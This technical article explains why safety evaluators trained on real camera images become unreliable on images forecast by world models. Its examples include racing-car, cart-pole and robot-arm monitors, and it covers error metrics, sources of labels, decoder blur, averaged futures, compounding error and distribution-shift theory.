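# Why safety monitors trained on real images fail on images forecast by world models

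## How a world model and an evaluator predict safety together

A world model is a neural network trained to predict how an environment will change, usually given the actions of a robot or other agent. In robotics, it often predicts the image that the robot's camera would record a few moments later. A second network, the evaluator, can then classify this forecast image as safe or unsafe. This lets a safety monitor warn of danger before the robot reaches it. However, the evaluator is usually trained on real camera images, and forecast images contain distortions that no camera produces, so its classifications are less reliable on the images that the monitor depends on.

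*Towards Safe World Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), defines a world model as a model that builds an internal state from past observations and actions, then uses that state to predict what an action will lead to. Such a model need not forecast images, and it may predict one step ahead or many.

### The racing car

Several experiments use CarRacing, a small computer game that shows a car from above on a randomly generated track. A controller steers, accelerates and brakes. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) recorded 10,000 runs with random actions and trained a world model on the recordings. In *How Safe Am I Given What I See?*, Mao, Sobolewski and Ruchkin (2023) turned this design into a safety monitor. In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) extended the work to newer networks and a small physical car.

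At time step t, the car has a true state xₜ, which includes its position and speed. The camera turns the state into an image yₜ, the controller turns the image into an action uₜ, and the game's physics turn the state and action into the next state. The monitor receives the images and actions but has no access to the state or the physics. The safety property φ(x) equals 1 if the state x is safe and 0 if it is unsafe; for the racing car, safe means on the track surface. The monitor has to predict φ(xₜ₊ₖ), the car's safety k steps from now, where k is the horizon. In the 2023 experiments, it used the last 15 frames, with horizons between 10 and 200 steps. It needs several frames because a single image doesn't show the car's speed or direction of travel. Even 15 frames don't fully determine the state, which is why Mao and colleagues estimate a probability of safety as well as a yes-or-no answer.

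The forecast begins with the encoder, e. Each frame in the 2023 set-up has 64 × 64 grey pixels, or 4,096 numbers, and the encoder compresses them into a latent state z of 32 numbers. A decoder, d, redraws an image from those 32 numbers. Together, the encoder and decoder form a variational autoencoder. Its training penalises differences between the original and redrawn frames, and also pushes the latent states towards a smooth distribution in which similar images lie close together. This smoothness matters for forecasting because, according to *How do Mixture Density RNNs Predict the Future?* (2019), it allows a small change in the latent state to produce a meaningful change in the picture. Compression on this scale loses detail. Ha and Schmidhuber found that their redrawn racing frames kept the essentials, but in a second game, a shooter, the redrawn scene did not reliably contain the right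 number of monsters.

The forecaster, f, takes the latent states of the past frames, along with the actions, and outputs a latent state for time t + k. In 2023, Mao and colleagues used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network that reads the sequence one step at a time and carries a running memory forward. In 2025 they added transformers, which relate every frame in the window to every other frame directly. Training needs only recordings. The encoder compresses the actual frame from k steps later, and training adjusts the forecaster's parameters to shrink the squared difference between its output and that compressed frame. Ha and Schmidhuber's forecaster instead predicts only the next latent state, as a probability distribution over the possibilities. To look further ahead, it draws a sample from the distribution, treats the sample as a real observation, and repeats.

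The decoder then redraws the forecast latent state as an image, ŷₜ₊ₖ. This is the forecast image. The evaluator, v, maps it to a verdict v(ŷₜ₊ₖ): 1 for on the track, 0 for off it. Written out in full, the prediction is

v(d(f(e(yₜ₋₁₄), …, e(yₜ)))),

with the actions left out for brevity.

The evaluator is a small image classifier with two convolutional layers and three linear ones. It is trained on recorded frames, which the simulator labels using the car's actual position. In 2023, Mao and colleagues reported 99.7% accuracy on such frames for the racing car, and the evaluator misclassified only about 0.5% of the off-track frames as safe.

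### Counting the errors

Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but a safety monitor's mistakes differ in their consequences. If the monitor labels a safe situation unsafe, the car stops or a human takes over unnecessarily. If it labels an unsafe situation safe, nobody intervenes and the car leaves the track. Mao and colleagues count "safe" as the positive class, so this dangerous error is a false positive. In some of the robotics literature, however, "positive" means that the monitor has detected a failure, so the dangerous error is a false negative.

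Suppose that two evaluators each classify 200 cases, of which 100 are safe and 100 unsafe.

| Case and verdict | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, labelled safe (true positive, TP) | 90 | 99 |
| Safe, labelled unsafe (false negative, FN) | 10 | 1 |
| Unsafe, labelled safe (false positive, FP) | 10 | 21 |
| Unsafe, labelled unsafe (true negative, TN) | 90 | 79 |
| F1 score | 0.90 | 0.90 |
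| False positive rate | 10% | 21% |

The F1 score combines precision, the share of "safe" verdicts that are correct, with recall, the share of safe cases that receive a "safe" verdict:

F1 = TP / (TP + (FP + FN) / 2).

The false positive rate is the share of unsafe cases that slip through:

FPR = FP / (FP + TN).

Both evaluators have the same F1 score, but B misses twice as many unsafe cases. F1 doesn't show this difference because it weighs missed unsafe cases and false alarms equally.

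A low false positive rate proves little on its own either, since an evaluator that labels everything unsafe has a rate of zero. In the 2023 experiments, one pipeline, which forecast images directly without latent states, labelled almost everything unsafe on the racing car at k = 20. Its false positive rate was 0.6%, but its F1 score was only 6.7%.

### Composite and monolithic predictors

The pipeline described so far is a composite predictor, which forecasts the future and then evaluates the forecast. A monolithic predictor skips the forecast and uses a single classifier to predict the verdict at time t + k directly from past frames or their latent states. This is simpler, but Mao and colleagues note that the classifier must be completely retrained whenever the horizon changes. It also produces no picture of the future that a person could inspect.

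Results from 2023 and 2025 disagree on whether composite or monolithic predictors do better at long horizons. In 2023, on the racing car, the F1 score of the composite predictor with an LSTM forecaster fell from about 93% at k = 20 to between 36% and 60% at k = 200, depending on the evaluator, while a monolithic LSTM scored 72% at k = 200. The 2025 paper reports that composite predictors do better over long horizons, as one would expect, since they learn how the car moves and monolithic predictors do not.

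The racing-car results are more mixed than that later claim suggests. The best composite predictor, which combined a transformer with an encoder that draws its latent codes from a learned codebook, scored 94.6%, 89.4% and 79.0% at horizons of 60, 120 and 180 steps, clearly above every monolithic predictor. With an ordinary encoder and an LSTM, the composite version had a lower F1 than the monolithic LSTM at all three horizons, although its false positive rate was much lower (16.8% against 26.6% at k = 60). Mao and colleagues did not test a monolithic predictor with the codebook encoder, so the encoder may account for as much of the improvement as the separate forecasting step. None of these predictors was safe in an everyday sense, since even the lowest false positive rate on the racing car was about 34% at 180 steps.

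### Images that no camera took

An evaluator learns from recorded images and labels, but a composite predictor applies it to forecast images. For recorded frames, a simulator can supply the labels because it records where the car was. With a physical car, someone has to label the images, which Mao and colleagues say takes 5 to 10 hours for just over 10,000 images from their small racing car. A forecast image has no recorded car position behind it because the decoder generated it. Forecast images can also have smeared shapes or, in some pipelines, inverted colours, and the evaluator's 99.7% accuracy was measured on images with neither. On strongly distorted forecasts of the racing car, its F1 score falls by more than a third. A monolithic predictor avoids this problem because all its input comes from a camera.

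### Three uses

The racing car illustrates runtime warning. The monitor runs alongside the controller, and a warning gives time to hand control to a human or a simpler fallback controller. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example for robot arms. It trains a failure detector on camera images from successful and failed runs, freezes it, and then trains a forecaster whose output goes into the same detector head. The forecaster predicts a compact representation rather than an image. An alarm sounds if either the current frame or the forecast crosses its threshold.

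Liu and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated manipulation tasks with two policies, the networks that choose the robot's actions. With the policy OpenVLA, the detector alone raised its first alarm an average of 45% of the way through a failed run, counting a missed failure as 100%. Adding the forecast lowered this to 33%. With the policy π₀, adding the forecast lowered the average from 47% to 40%, but the forecast alone averaged 46%, hardly earlier than the detector. Part of the benefit therefore comes from giving the monitor two chances to sound the alarm. *FARM* (2026) reviews other monitors, including one that treats the world model's uncertainty about the future as the sign of failure.

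A planner uses forecasts to help choose actions. *Evolutionary Planning in Latent Space* (2020) uses a search procedure that runs candidate action sequences for the racing car through the world model and scores each by its predicted reward. A planner that has to avoid danger also needs a prediction of whether each candidate is safe. Mistakes do more harm here than in a passive monitor, because the search favours the actions with the best scores, including those that score well by mistake. Wang and colleagues write that a wrong forecast can make an unsafe action look acceptable.

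Ha and Schmidhuber ran into a related problem when they trained a controller entirely inside a world model of the shooter game, where the aim is to survive the monsters' fireballs. With the model's randomness turned down, the monsters in the model stopped shooting, and the controller survived 2,086 of a possible 2,100 steps there. In the real game it lasted 193 steps, slightly worse than acting at random. More randomness made the model harder to exploit, and at the best setting the controller survived 1,092 steps in the real game.

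Developers also use world models to test robot policies before running them on hardware. Physical trials take up robot time, and somebody has to reset the scene after each one. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) lets the policy act inside a video model instead. *RoboWorld* (2026) uses the same loop, in which the policy picks an action from the current frame and the video model generates the next frame. At the end, a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, scores the video. A monolithic predictor that skips the generated frames wouldn't work here, because the policy needs frames to act on. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) also used generated video to search for unsafe behaviour, and checked its evaluation system against more than 1,600 real-world trials.

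Most such checks test whether policies that succeed in the video model also succeed in reality. *ProWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.95 between generated and real success rates, across three policies and four tasks. That is good evidence that the method can rank policies, but weaker evidence about any single success rate. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) acknowledges that predicted and real rates do not always match, and *ProWorld* warns that hallucinated interactions can inflate the estimated success rate and hide real failures. Even with a correlation of 0.95, the generated success rate could be too high for every policy, and overestimates are the main concern in a safety test.

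## What the correct label for a forecast image is

The correct label for a recorded frame is φ(x), where x is the car's state when the camera took the picture. A forecast image has no such state. Mao and colleagues give this as the reason forecasts come without safety labels, since forecasts are samples from a model, "without a physical ground truth". However, they describe the evaluator as determining φ(ŷₜ₊ₖ), the safety of an image, which is undefined because they define φ on states.

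The same question came up earlier in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from numerical rewards. Talvitie (2018), in *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model*, describes a game in which a ship fires at three targets. The agent loses 1 point for each shot and gains 20 for hitting the middle of a target or 10 for hitting it elsewhere. An explosion on the screen shows which kind of hit it was. The world model predicts each pixel from a 7 × 5 patch of neighbouring pixels, which is too small to include the bullet under the target. As a result, after a hit the model draws a malformed explosion that never appears in the real game.

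Data from the game cannot determine the correct reward for the malformed screen, because the game produces only well-formed screens. Even a reward function that is right on every screen the game can reach could assign the malformed screen any value. Talvitie offers the intuition that 20 points would serve a planner best, since the model has in effect simulated a hit in the middle, but adds that this interpretation is specific to this flawed model.

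### Two meanings of "correct"

A forecast image can be labeled by depicted safety or by the actual outcome. Depicted safety is whether the scene in the image is safe. For the racing car, this means whether the drawn car is on the drawn track, which can be judged without knowing anything about the real car. The actual outcome, φ(xₜ₊ₖ), is whether the real car is on the track at the forecast time. If the forecast shows the car on the track but the real car is off the track at that time, the verdict "safe" is correct about depicted safety and wrong about the actual outcome.

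The correct label depends on what someone wants to find out. An operator who relies on a monitor's warnings cares about the actual outcome. An engineer who wants to know whether the evaluator can handle smeared images needs labels for the safety depicted in the image, since otherwise the forecaster's mistakes count as evaluator errors. Mao and colleagues use both. They score whole pipelines by comparing verdicts with the recorded outcome k steps later, and they score evaluators on distorted forecasts against hand labels, which presumably follow what the picture shows.

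In some forecast images, the depicted scene is neither clearly safe nor clearly unsafe. The decoder may smear the car across the edge of the track, or draw two cars, one on the track and one off it. The real car will still be either on or off the track, but the image doesn't show which. Even mild blur can have this effect when the scene is close to the boundary between safe and unsafe. Mao, Dai and colleagues (2024) point out in *Zero-shot Safety Prediction for Autonomous Robots with Foundation World Models* that a shift of a few pixels in a car's position may mean a collision. They measure forecast quality by the position of each object instead of by average pixel error, and they leave missing objects and "ghost" objects to future work.

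Annotators who have to choose between "safe" and "unsafe" will label even forecast images that are too unclear to judge, and those labels will look as certain as any others. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which compares robot failures in generated videos with failures in reference runs, uses "Indeterminate" for a confirmed failure whose type is unclear and "unknown" for an unclear stage. Those labels describe how the robot failed, not whether it failed, but safety labels for forecast images need a similar option for when an annotator can't tell whether the image is safe.

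### How the two errors combine

V is the evaluator's verdict v(ŷₜ₊ₖ), D is whether the forecast image shows a safe state, and A is the actual outcome φ(xₜ₊ₖ). Each is 1 for safe or 0 for unsafe. We assume for now that D has a definite value for every image.

If the evaluator reads the picture correctly, then V = D. If the picture represents the outcome correctly, then D = A. When both hold, V = A and the monitor is right. So whenever the monitor is wrong, at least one of the two must have failed. The probability that at least one of two events occurs is never more than the sum of their probabilities, which gives

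P(V ≠ A) ≤ P(V ≠ D) + P(D ≠ A).

The first term on the right is the chance that the evaluator mislabels the picture, and the second is the chance that the picture misrepresents the outcome. If a share q of the pictures is indeterminate, the monitor could be wrong on all of them, so q is added to the right-hand side and the other two terms count only the determinate pictures.

The first term refers to forecast images, so a high score on recorded frames puts no limit on it. The second term doesn't measure image quality, since a blurred image can show the car on the correct side of the track's edge and a sharp one can show it on the wrong side.

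The sum is only an upper limit because the errors can cancel. Suppose that the picture shows the car on the track, the evaluator mistakenly calls it off the track, and the real car has in fact left the track. Two mistakes have produced the right answer. With only two possible labels, this happens every time both errors occur together, so the exact formula is

P(V ≠ A) = P(V ≠ D) + P(D ≠ A) − 2 P(V ≠ D and D ≠ A).

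A monitor can get worse when its evaluator reads forecast images more accurately, because a misreading can cancel out an error in the forecast. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 forecast images, 200 misrepresent the outcome and the evaluator misreads 100. If no image has both errors, the monitor is wrong 300 times. If 50 images have both, it is wrong 200 times, and if all 100 misread images also misrepresent the outcome, it is wrong 100 times. With an evaluator that read every image correctly, the monitor would be wrong 200 times in all three cases, which is fewer errors than before in the first case, the same number in the second, and twice as many in the third.

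Talvitie derives a bound for rewards that is similarly split into the reward model's error on real states and the world model's error in generating states. This bound includes the maximum reward error whenever the world model generates a wrong state. Talvitie also proves a tighter bound that compares the reward predicted at each step of the world model's run with the environment's reward at the same step, so a wrong state adds no error if its predicted reward matches the environment's. The proof holds for deterministic environments in which actions are chosen without looking at the current state.

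For the dangerous error, an unsafe case that the monitor calls safe, the split needs no inequality:

P(V = 1, A = 0) = P(V = 1, D = 0, A = 0) + P(V = 1, D = 1, A = 0).

The first term covers cases where the image shows the danger but the evaluator fails to detect it. The second covers cases where the image shows a safe scene and the evaluator correctly classifies it as safe. Training the evaluator to classify distorted images more accurately can reduce only the first term.

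Experiments with robot arms suggest that the second term can be large. In *BridgeV2W* (2026), human raters judged whether the robot succeeded in the generated videos, which rules out errors by a machine evaluator. The success rates still tended to be higher than on the real robot. In the failure cases the paper describes, the model generated a successful grasp even after small perturbations that made the real grasp fail. The raters may have misread some videos, but the paper attributes the overestimates to the generated grasps.

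*World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly on a physical robot arm that picks up and places a cup. The researchers altered successful action sequences, ran them on the arm to confirm that they failed, and then had a world model predict the result of the same actions. They scored each prediction by whether its encoding was closer to that of the recorded success or the recorded failure. A model fine-tuned only on successful demonstrations gave success-like predictions for 27 of 30 failing sequences across two evaluations. Two models also fine-tuned on verified failures gave 10 and 12 such predictions. Distance between encodings is a rough substitute for what a person would see in the image, but the difference between the models is large, and it came from changing the world model, with no evaluator involved.

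Forecast images can also show a failure that the policy did not cause. *RoboWorld* describes runs in which the policy picks up the correct object and the object then vanishes because of a model error. A scorer limited to success or failure would record these runs as failures.

A forecast image can be wrong about nearly everything and still give D = A. In one example from WorldFailBench, the real robot grasps a cloth and drops it, while the generated robot reaches for the basket instead. Both runs fail, so the outcome labels agree, but an engineer would draw the wrong lesson from the generated video. Zhang and colleagues tested seven world models on simulated two-armed tasks and found that their predictions of how often policies failed through bad planning or bad execution were off by 15.9 to 33.5 percentage points on average. This kind of mismatch may not matter much for a monitor that only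 has to sound an alarm, but it matters to someone who uses the forecast to decide what to fix.

### The average of two futures

Forecast images can look flawless and still misrepresent the outcome every time. The following example is constructed, not an experimental result, and uses cart pole, the second test system in the 2023 and 2025 experiments. A cart moves left and right to balance a pole hinged on top of it, and Mao and colleagues count the pole as safe while it leans no more than 6 degrees to either side.

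Suppose that the recent frames leave two futures equally likely: k steps from now, the pole will lean at either +8 degrees or −8 degrees. Both are unsafe, so the probability of safety is zero. Let z₊ and z₋ be the latent states of the two future images. A forecaster trained to minimise squared error, as the latent forecasters in these experiments were, does best on average by choosing the z that minimises

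½‖z − z₊‖² + ½‖z − z₋‖².

Setting the derivative to zero gives z = (z₊ + z₋)/2, the midpoint. The image it decodes to depends on the latent space. Since a variational autoencoder tends to place similar images close together, points between z₊ and z₋ may decode to images of the pole at the angles in between, in which case the midpoint decodes to a clean, upright pole.

The evaluator labels the image "safe" because it shows an upright pole. This label is correct for the image, so V = D = 1, but A = 0 in both futures. The chance of misreading is therefore 0, the chance of misrepresentation is 1, and the monitor is wrong every time. Neither a sharper decoder nor an evaluator that classifies images more accurately would correct the error.

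Averaging pixels would leave a visible trace, such as two faint poles, but averaging latent states can produce a clean upright pole with no sign of the averaging. *Learning to track environment state via predictive autoencoding* (2021) notes that averages over possible future images are often blurred and unlike real ones, and gives the extreme case that the average of all YouTube videos is a grey still image. *Flow Matching in Feature Space for Stochastic World Modeling* (2026) offers some experimental support for the latent version of the problem. In its experiments, the latent error of a deterministic forecaster grew much faster with the horizon than that of a forecaster that samples possible futures. The paper attributes this to the deterministic forecast drifting away from every valid future. However, the comparison somewhat favours the sampling forecaster, because its score came from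 the best of three samples.

In the cart-pole example, a forecaster that sampled one future would show the pole at +8 or −8 degrees. The pole would be on the wrong side half the time, but the forecast would still be correct about safety every time. Talvitie's tighter bound allows for this case, in which the predicted state is wrong but its reward is correct.

The evaluator could learn that an upright pole from this forecaster means danger only if it learned from actual outcomes instead of from what the images show. Even then, it would fail if the forecaster drew the same upright pole in cases where the pole really does stay upright, because identical images would have opposite outcomes.

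If the pole in the example were instead equally likely to end up at 0 or +8 degrees, neither "safe" nor "unsafe" could be right more than half the time, and no component could remove that limit. The probability of safety would be 0.5, but any single run would give only a 1 or a 0.

### Where labels can come from

| Source of the label | What it measures | Main cost | Covers actions never taken? |
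|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded outcome at the same time step | Actual outcome | Recording and labelling real runs | No |
| Human annotation of the picture | Depicted safety | Annotators' time for every forecast | Yes |
| Running the actions in a simulator | Actual outcome in the simulator | Building a simulator that behaves like the real system | Yes |

The recorded outcome is the easiest label to obtain when recordings already exist. The forecaster receives frames up to time t, and its forecast for time t + k gets the real system's label at t + k. *ContactGuard* (2026), a monitor for robot grasping, does this with latent states. It runs the predictor forward under the recorded actions and pairs the predicted states with the recorded clip's label. Evaluators trained on these labels learn to predict outcomes, which may conflict with what the forecast image shows. In the first cart-pole example,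 the image of a clean upright pole would be labeled "unsafe".

Even when the forecaster is perfect, a forecast image can conflict with the label taken from the recorded run. If the pole is equally likely to end at 0 or +8 degrees, the forecaster may sample 0 while the recorded run ends at +8. The forecast is a valid outcome, but its label describes a different one. Comparing one forecast with one recorded run works cleanly only when the starting state and the actions determine the outcome.

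Unlike any reading of the picture, the recorded outcome covers dangers the camera can't see. Mao and colleagues restrict their method to systems whose safety can be judged from the sensor data, which excludes, for example, an aircraft whose structural safety depends on stresses inside its components. Even a real photograph of that aircraft doesn't show whether it is safe. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) adds touch readings to the camera images and trains its failure classifier on imagined trajectories with recorded labels for spills.

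Human annotators instead judge what the picture shows and need no matching real run, so they can label any forecast. Mao and colleagues hand-labelled test sets of 500 forecasts, but call labelling at scale impractical. *DreamTrue* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected annotations for 44,900 robot videos, but these mark visible defects, such as an object that rises after the gripper has missed it, and not safety. In its evaluation, three annotators agreed fairly well on whether a video had any defect, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A video with no visible defect can still show the wrong outcome, and agreement between annotators would not reveal this.

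A planner makes the shortage of outcome labels much worse. It may forecast the results of a hundred candidate action sequences but carry out only one, so the other ninety-nine have forecast images but no recorded outcome. A runtime monitor also causes labels to be lost, specifically for cases it flags as dangerous. If it warns that the car will leave the track and a human takes over, nobody finds out whether the car would have left the track.

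Testing a policy inside a world model causes a related problem, because the policy reacts to generated frames and its actions soon differ from those in any real run. Zhang and colleagues match the task, policy and starting conditions, then compare how often each kind of failure occurs over many episodes. This tests the world model as a whole but doesn't give individual forecast images an outcome label.

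A simulator can fill the gap because it can return to an earlier moment. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) restores the complete simulator state and runs several action sequences from it. Every run therefore starts with the same pole position, hidden velocities and contact between objects, so differences in the result come from the actions. On hardware, someone has to set the scene up again, and the new setup only approximately matches the original.

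Xu and colleagues label deliberately spoiled action sequences only after running them. Of 1,680 such sequences in one simulated test set, 1,196 still succeeded, so assuming that they all failed would have mislabelled 71% of them. In another test, where they did not rerun the altered actions, they claim to measure only how sensitive the predictions are to the change, not whether the model detects real failures. A label from a simulator can still be wrong for the real robot, because a grasp that holds in simulation can slip in reality if the simulator's friction or contact forces are wrong.

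## How forecast images come to differ from real ones, and what kind of shift this is

The forecaster and the decoder both introduce errors into a forecast image. Several of these errors come from how developers train the networks, so training on more data of the same kind doesn't remove them.

### Detail lost in the decoder

The decoder distorts images even when the forecast latent state is exactly right. Mao and colleagues write the training loss for the encoder and decoder as

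L = L_recon + λ₁ L_latent.

L_recon is the mean squared pixel difference between a frame and its redrawn version, and L_latent, weighted by λ₁, smooths the latent space.

L_recon weights every pixel equally. Suppose the car covers 12 of the 4,096 pixels in a racing frame, with brightness running from 0 to 1. A decoder that erases the car, getting each of those pixels wrong by 0.5, adds 12 × 0.5² / 4,096, or about 0.0007, to the loss. A decoder that draws the whole frame too bright by 0.03, which hardly anyone would notice, adds 0.0009, so training penalises this harmless error more than the missing car.

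The latent term, L_latent, contributes blur. The encoder maps each frame to a distribution over latent states, and the decoder reconstructs the frame from a random sample of that distribution. L_latent makes these distributions more alike, so those of similar frames overlap and the same latent state can come from several frames. The decoder minimizes squared error for that state by outputting the average of those frames. If the car's position differs between them, the car looks smeared in the average.

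A forecaster can also output latent states that the encoder never produces from real frames, and the decoder is not trained on these. Mao and colleagues (2024) blame this for duplicated and missing objects in forecasts of the cart pole and of a lunar lander, a simulated spacecraft that must land within a set zone. The lander's forecasts had a mean squared pixel error of 0.19 at horizons of both 10 and 60 steps, while a method that copies the latest camera frame and shifts the objects in it stayed below 0.003. The distortion had therefore reached its full size within 10 steps, so errors that build up over a long horizon cannot be the main cause. On the cart pole, however, the error of the same kind of model roughly doubled between 10 and 30 steps, from 0.003 to 0.006.

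### Blur from averaging possible futures

The forecaster adds a second round of averaging, because squared error is lowest when it predicts the mean of the possible futures, as in the cart-pole example. *Deep multi-scale video prediction beyond mean square error* (Mathieu, Couprie and LeCun, 2015) points out that this is why forecasts made directly in pixels get blurrier the further ahead they go. Training on absolute error weakens the effect but doesn't remove it, because the best forecast is then the median, which can lie anywhere between two equally likely values.

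The averaging can make a forecast less accurate than a copy of the last camera frame. Mathieu and colleagues scored forecasts on 378 video clips of human actions, counting only the moving parts of each image. They used the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic measure on which a score 3 decibels higher means about half the squared pixel error. A network trained on squared error scored 27.6 decibels for the next frame and 22.5 for the one after, while repeating the last camera frame scored 28.6 and 26.3.

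Their main remedy was adversarial training, in which a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell real continuations of a video from generated ones. An average of two futures is easier to recognise as generated than either future alone. Combined with a penalty on blurred edges, adversarial training raised the scores to 31.5 and 28.0, although these networks also had extra training on larger image patches. The discriminator accepts any realistic continuation, including one that won't happen. Mathieu and colleagues kept squared error in the training loss because a generator can otherwise fool the discriminator with frames far from the recorded ones.

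### Errors that compound

Many forecasters, like Ha and Schmidhuber's, predict far ahead by feeding each output back in as input. Ctrl-World, a video model for robot arms, keeps a buffer of six recent frames, generates the next five for each of three cameras, adds them to the buffer and repeats. The buffer holds recorded frames during training, but in use it holds only generated frames after the first few steps.

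Bardhan, Drozdik and colleagues (2026) say in *Persistent Robot World Models* that this mismatch, known as exposure bias, makes long forecasts deteriorate. In one example, a bowl dissolves into a shapeless blob within seconds. They argue that more training on recorded histories can't solve the problem, since those histories never contain the model's own mistakes.

A simple bound shows how quickly errors can grow. Let eₖ be the error after k steps, let ε be the new error that each step adds, and let L be the factor by which a step enlarges the error already present. Then eₖ ≤ L eₖ₋₁ + ε, and starting from a perfect frame,

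eₖ ≤ ε (1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹).

After 20 steps, the limit is about 9ε if L = 0.9, 20ε if L = 1, and 57ε if L = 1.1. Error accumulates this way in any imperfect model that takes repeated steps. Exposure bias makes the accumulation worse because a step from a corrupted history adds more error than ε, which developers usually measure on recorded histories.

L is likely to be large when objects touch, since a difference of a few millimetres determines whether a gripper holds a cup or misses it. *RoboWorld* reports scenes that stay stable until the robot touches an object, which may then disintegrate. *WorldPhy* (2026), a benchmark that scores 13 world models on physical plausibility, also found that they perform poorly on interactions between robots and objects.

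A forecaster that predicts time t + k directly from time t, like the latent forecasters in the 2023 racing-car experiments, avoids the loop. However, it faces k steps of uncertainty at once, so training it with squared error makes it average over more possible futures.

### Situations missing from the training data

Forecasts also go wrong when the actions or the scene differ from anything in the recordings. Robot recordings consist mostly of successful demonstrations, so they contain few missed grasps. To test the effect of this, Li and colleagues created 160 altered action sequences by shifting the final position of the robot's arm in recorded runs. They then asked three annotators to look for defects in the resulting videos.

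Before they corrected the problem, their model reproduced recorded runs better than four competing models, with a PSNR of 22.7 against 20.7 for the next best. Under altered actions, however, 48% of its videos had an interaction defect, such as an object moving without support. A competing model, GE-Sim 2.0, had a PSNR of 19.9 on the recorded runs but interaction defects in only 7.5% of its videos under altered actions. Image quality on familiar actions therefore did not reliably predict interaction defects on unfamiliar ones. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that generated runs often understated how much a change to the scene affected the robot's success.

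Mao and colleagues (2025) distinguish image distortions from new trajectories as sources of shift. Forecasting a scene and drawing it as an image both add distortions, so a decoded forecast can look unfamiliar to the evaluator even when the car is doing something ordinary. The trajectory can also be new, in which case even a perfect camera image would be unfamiliar. They adapt the evaluator during use to address the distortions and rely on calibrated probabilities for new trajectories.

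On a recorded run, an engineer can tell these sources apart by giving the evaluator three versions of the same moment: the camera frame yₜ₊ₖ, the redrawn frame d(e(yₜ₊ₖ)) and the forecast ŷₜ₊ₖ. Errors on the camera frame come from the evaluator's handling of the situation. Additional errors on the redrawn frame come from the encoder and decoder, and further errors on the forecast come from the forecaster. If the labels are recorded outcomes, the forecaster's errors include cases where the forecast clearly shows the wrong thing. This separation is approximate, because an unfamiliar scene makes all three networks less reliable.

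### Covariate shift or concept shift?

The 2024 paper by Mao and colleagues classifies the shift from camera images to distorted forecasts as covariate shift. With p_real for camera frames and p_fc for forecasts, the claim is

p_fc(φ | y) = p_real(φ | y), while p_fc(y) ≠ p_real(y).

Under covariate shift, a given image implies the same chance of safety whether a camera or a decoder produced it, and only the mix of images changes. If that chance depends on which one produced the image, the shift is a concept shift. A rule that is right for every possible camera image stays right on forecasts under covariate shift, but gives wrong answers on some forecasts under concept shift.

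Whether the equation holds depends on what φ means for a forecast. If φ means whether the scene in the image is safe, the equation is nearly true by definition, since two identical images show the same scene. If φ means the actual outcome, which the monitor has to predict, the equation also depends on the forecaster. For example, the car would have to be safe as often when a forecast shows it on the track as when a camera frame does.

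This is plausible for mild blur. If the car is well inside the track, a slightly blurred picture still shows that, and the real car is probably on the track. Near the edge, the same blur can make it unclear whether the car is on the track.

The equation fails when the world model erases obstacles. Suppose that 10% of futures have an obstacle in the robot's path, that only these are unsafe, and that the world model erases the obstacle in a quarter of them. A camera frame that shows a clear path is then always safe. But 92.5% of forecasts show a clear path, the 90% that are really clear plus the 2.5% with an erased obstacle, so about 2.7% of the clear-looking forecasts are unsafe. The missing objects that Mao and colleagues report in the same 2024 paper are therefore evidence against their classification. The equation also fails when the world model averages futures, as with the upright pole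 that is the average of two falls.

Inverted colours can mislead an evaluator even about depicted safety. If the track is darker than the grass in grey camera frames, the evaluator can learn that a dark surface under the car means "safe". Inversion makes the track light and the grass dark, which reverses the relation between shade and safety, so an evaluator relying on this cue would label a car on the grass "safe". A person who notices the inversion can still read the picture correctly.

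Mao and colleagues introduce a smaller violation by resampling their training data so that safe and unsafe cases are equally common. This changes p(φ | y) for ambiguous images. If 90% of cases are safe in normal use, an image that then has a 90% chance of being safe has only a 50% chance in the balanced data. Resampling doesn't affect images that are certainly safe or certainly unsafe.

The equation is neither true nor false for forecasts unlike any camera frame, such as one with two half-drawn cars, because p_real(φ | y) is undefined for them.

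### Why reweighting camera images fails

Under covariate shift, statisticians have a standard correction called importance weighting. It gives each labelled camera image the weight w(y) = p_fc(y) / p_real(y), so that images resembling forecasts count for more. If ℓ is the evaluator's loss on one image, then

E_fc[ℓ(v(y), φ)] = E_real[w(y) ℓ(v(y), φ)].

The right-hand side uses only labelled camera images, so in principle a developer could estimate or train for performance on forecasts without labelling any.

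The equation works only if p_real(y) is above zero wherever p_fc(y) is, and in practice p_real(y) has to be well above zero. Suppose a kind of blur appears in 1 in 1,000 camera frames but in 40% of forecasts. Each camera frame with that blur gets a weight of 400. A set of 10,000 camera frames has about ten of them, which together carry 40% of the total weight, so a single mistake among them changes the estimated error rate by 4 percentage points.

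If 30% of forecasts show doubled or dissolved cars that never appear in camera frames, no weighting of those frames can represent them. The estimate of the evaluator's error rate then covers only the other 70% of forecasts, and the rate on the missing 30% could be anything from 0 to 100%.

Forecast and real images may barely overlap at the level of exact pixels. The racing-car decoder turns 32 numbers into 4,096 pixels, so its images form a very thin surface in the space of all possible images. Camera frames form another thin surface, and the two may barely touch even when their images look alike to a person. A developer could instead compute the weights from a few features, such as the car's distance from the track's edge. This restores the overlap, but it requires forecasts and camera frames with the same features to be equally likely to be safe, which isn't true when forecasts erase obstacles.

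### A bound that allows for concept shift

Ben-David and colleagues, in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010), proved a bound that doesn't require overlap or an unchanged p(φ | y). For an evaluator v from a given class of classifiers,

ε_fc(v) ≤ ε_real(v) + ½ d + λ.

The term ε_real(v) is the evaluator's error rate on camera frames, which is about 0.3% for the 2023 racing-car evaluator. The divergence d is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of evaluators in the class, between how often the two disagree on camera frames and how often they disagree on forecasts. The last term, λ, is the smallest total error, on camera frames plus forecasts, that any single evaluator in the class can achieve.

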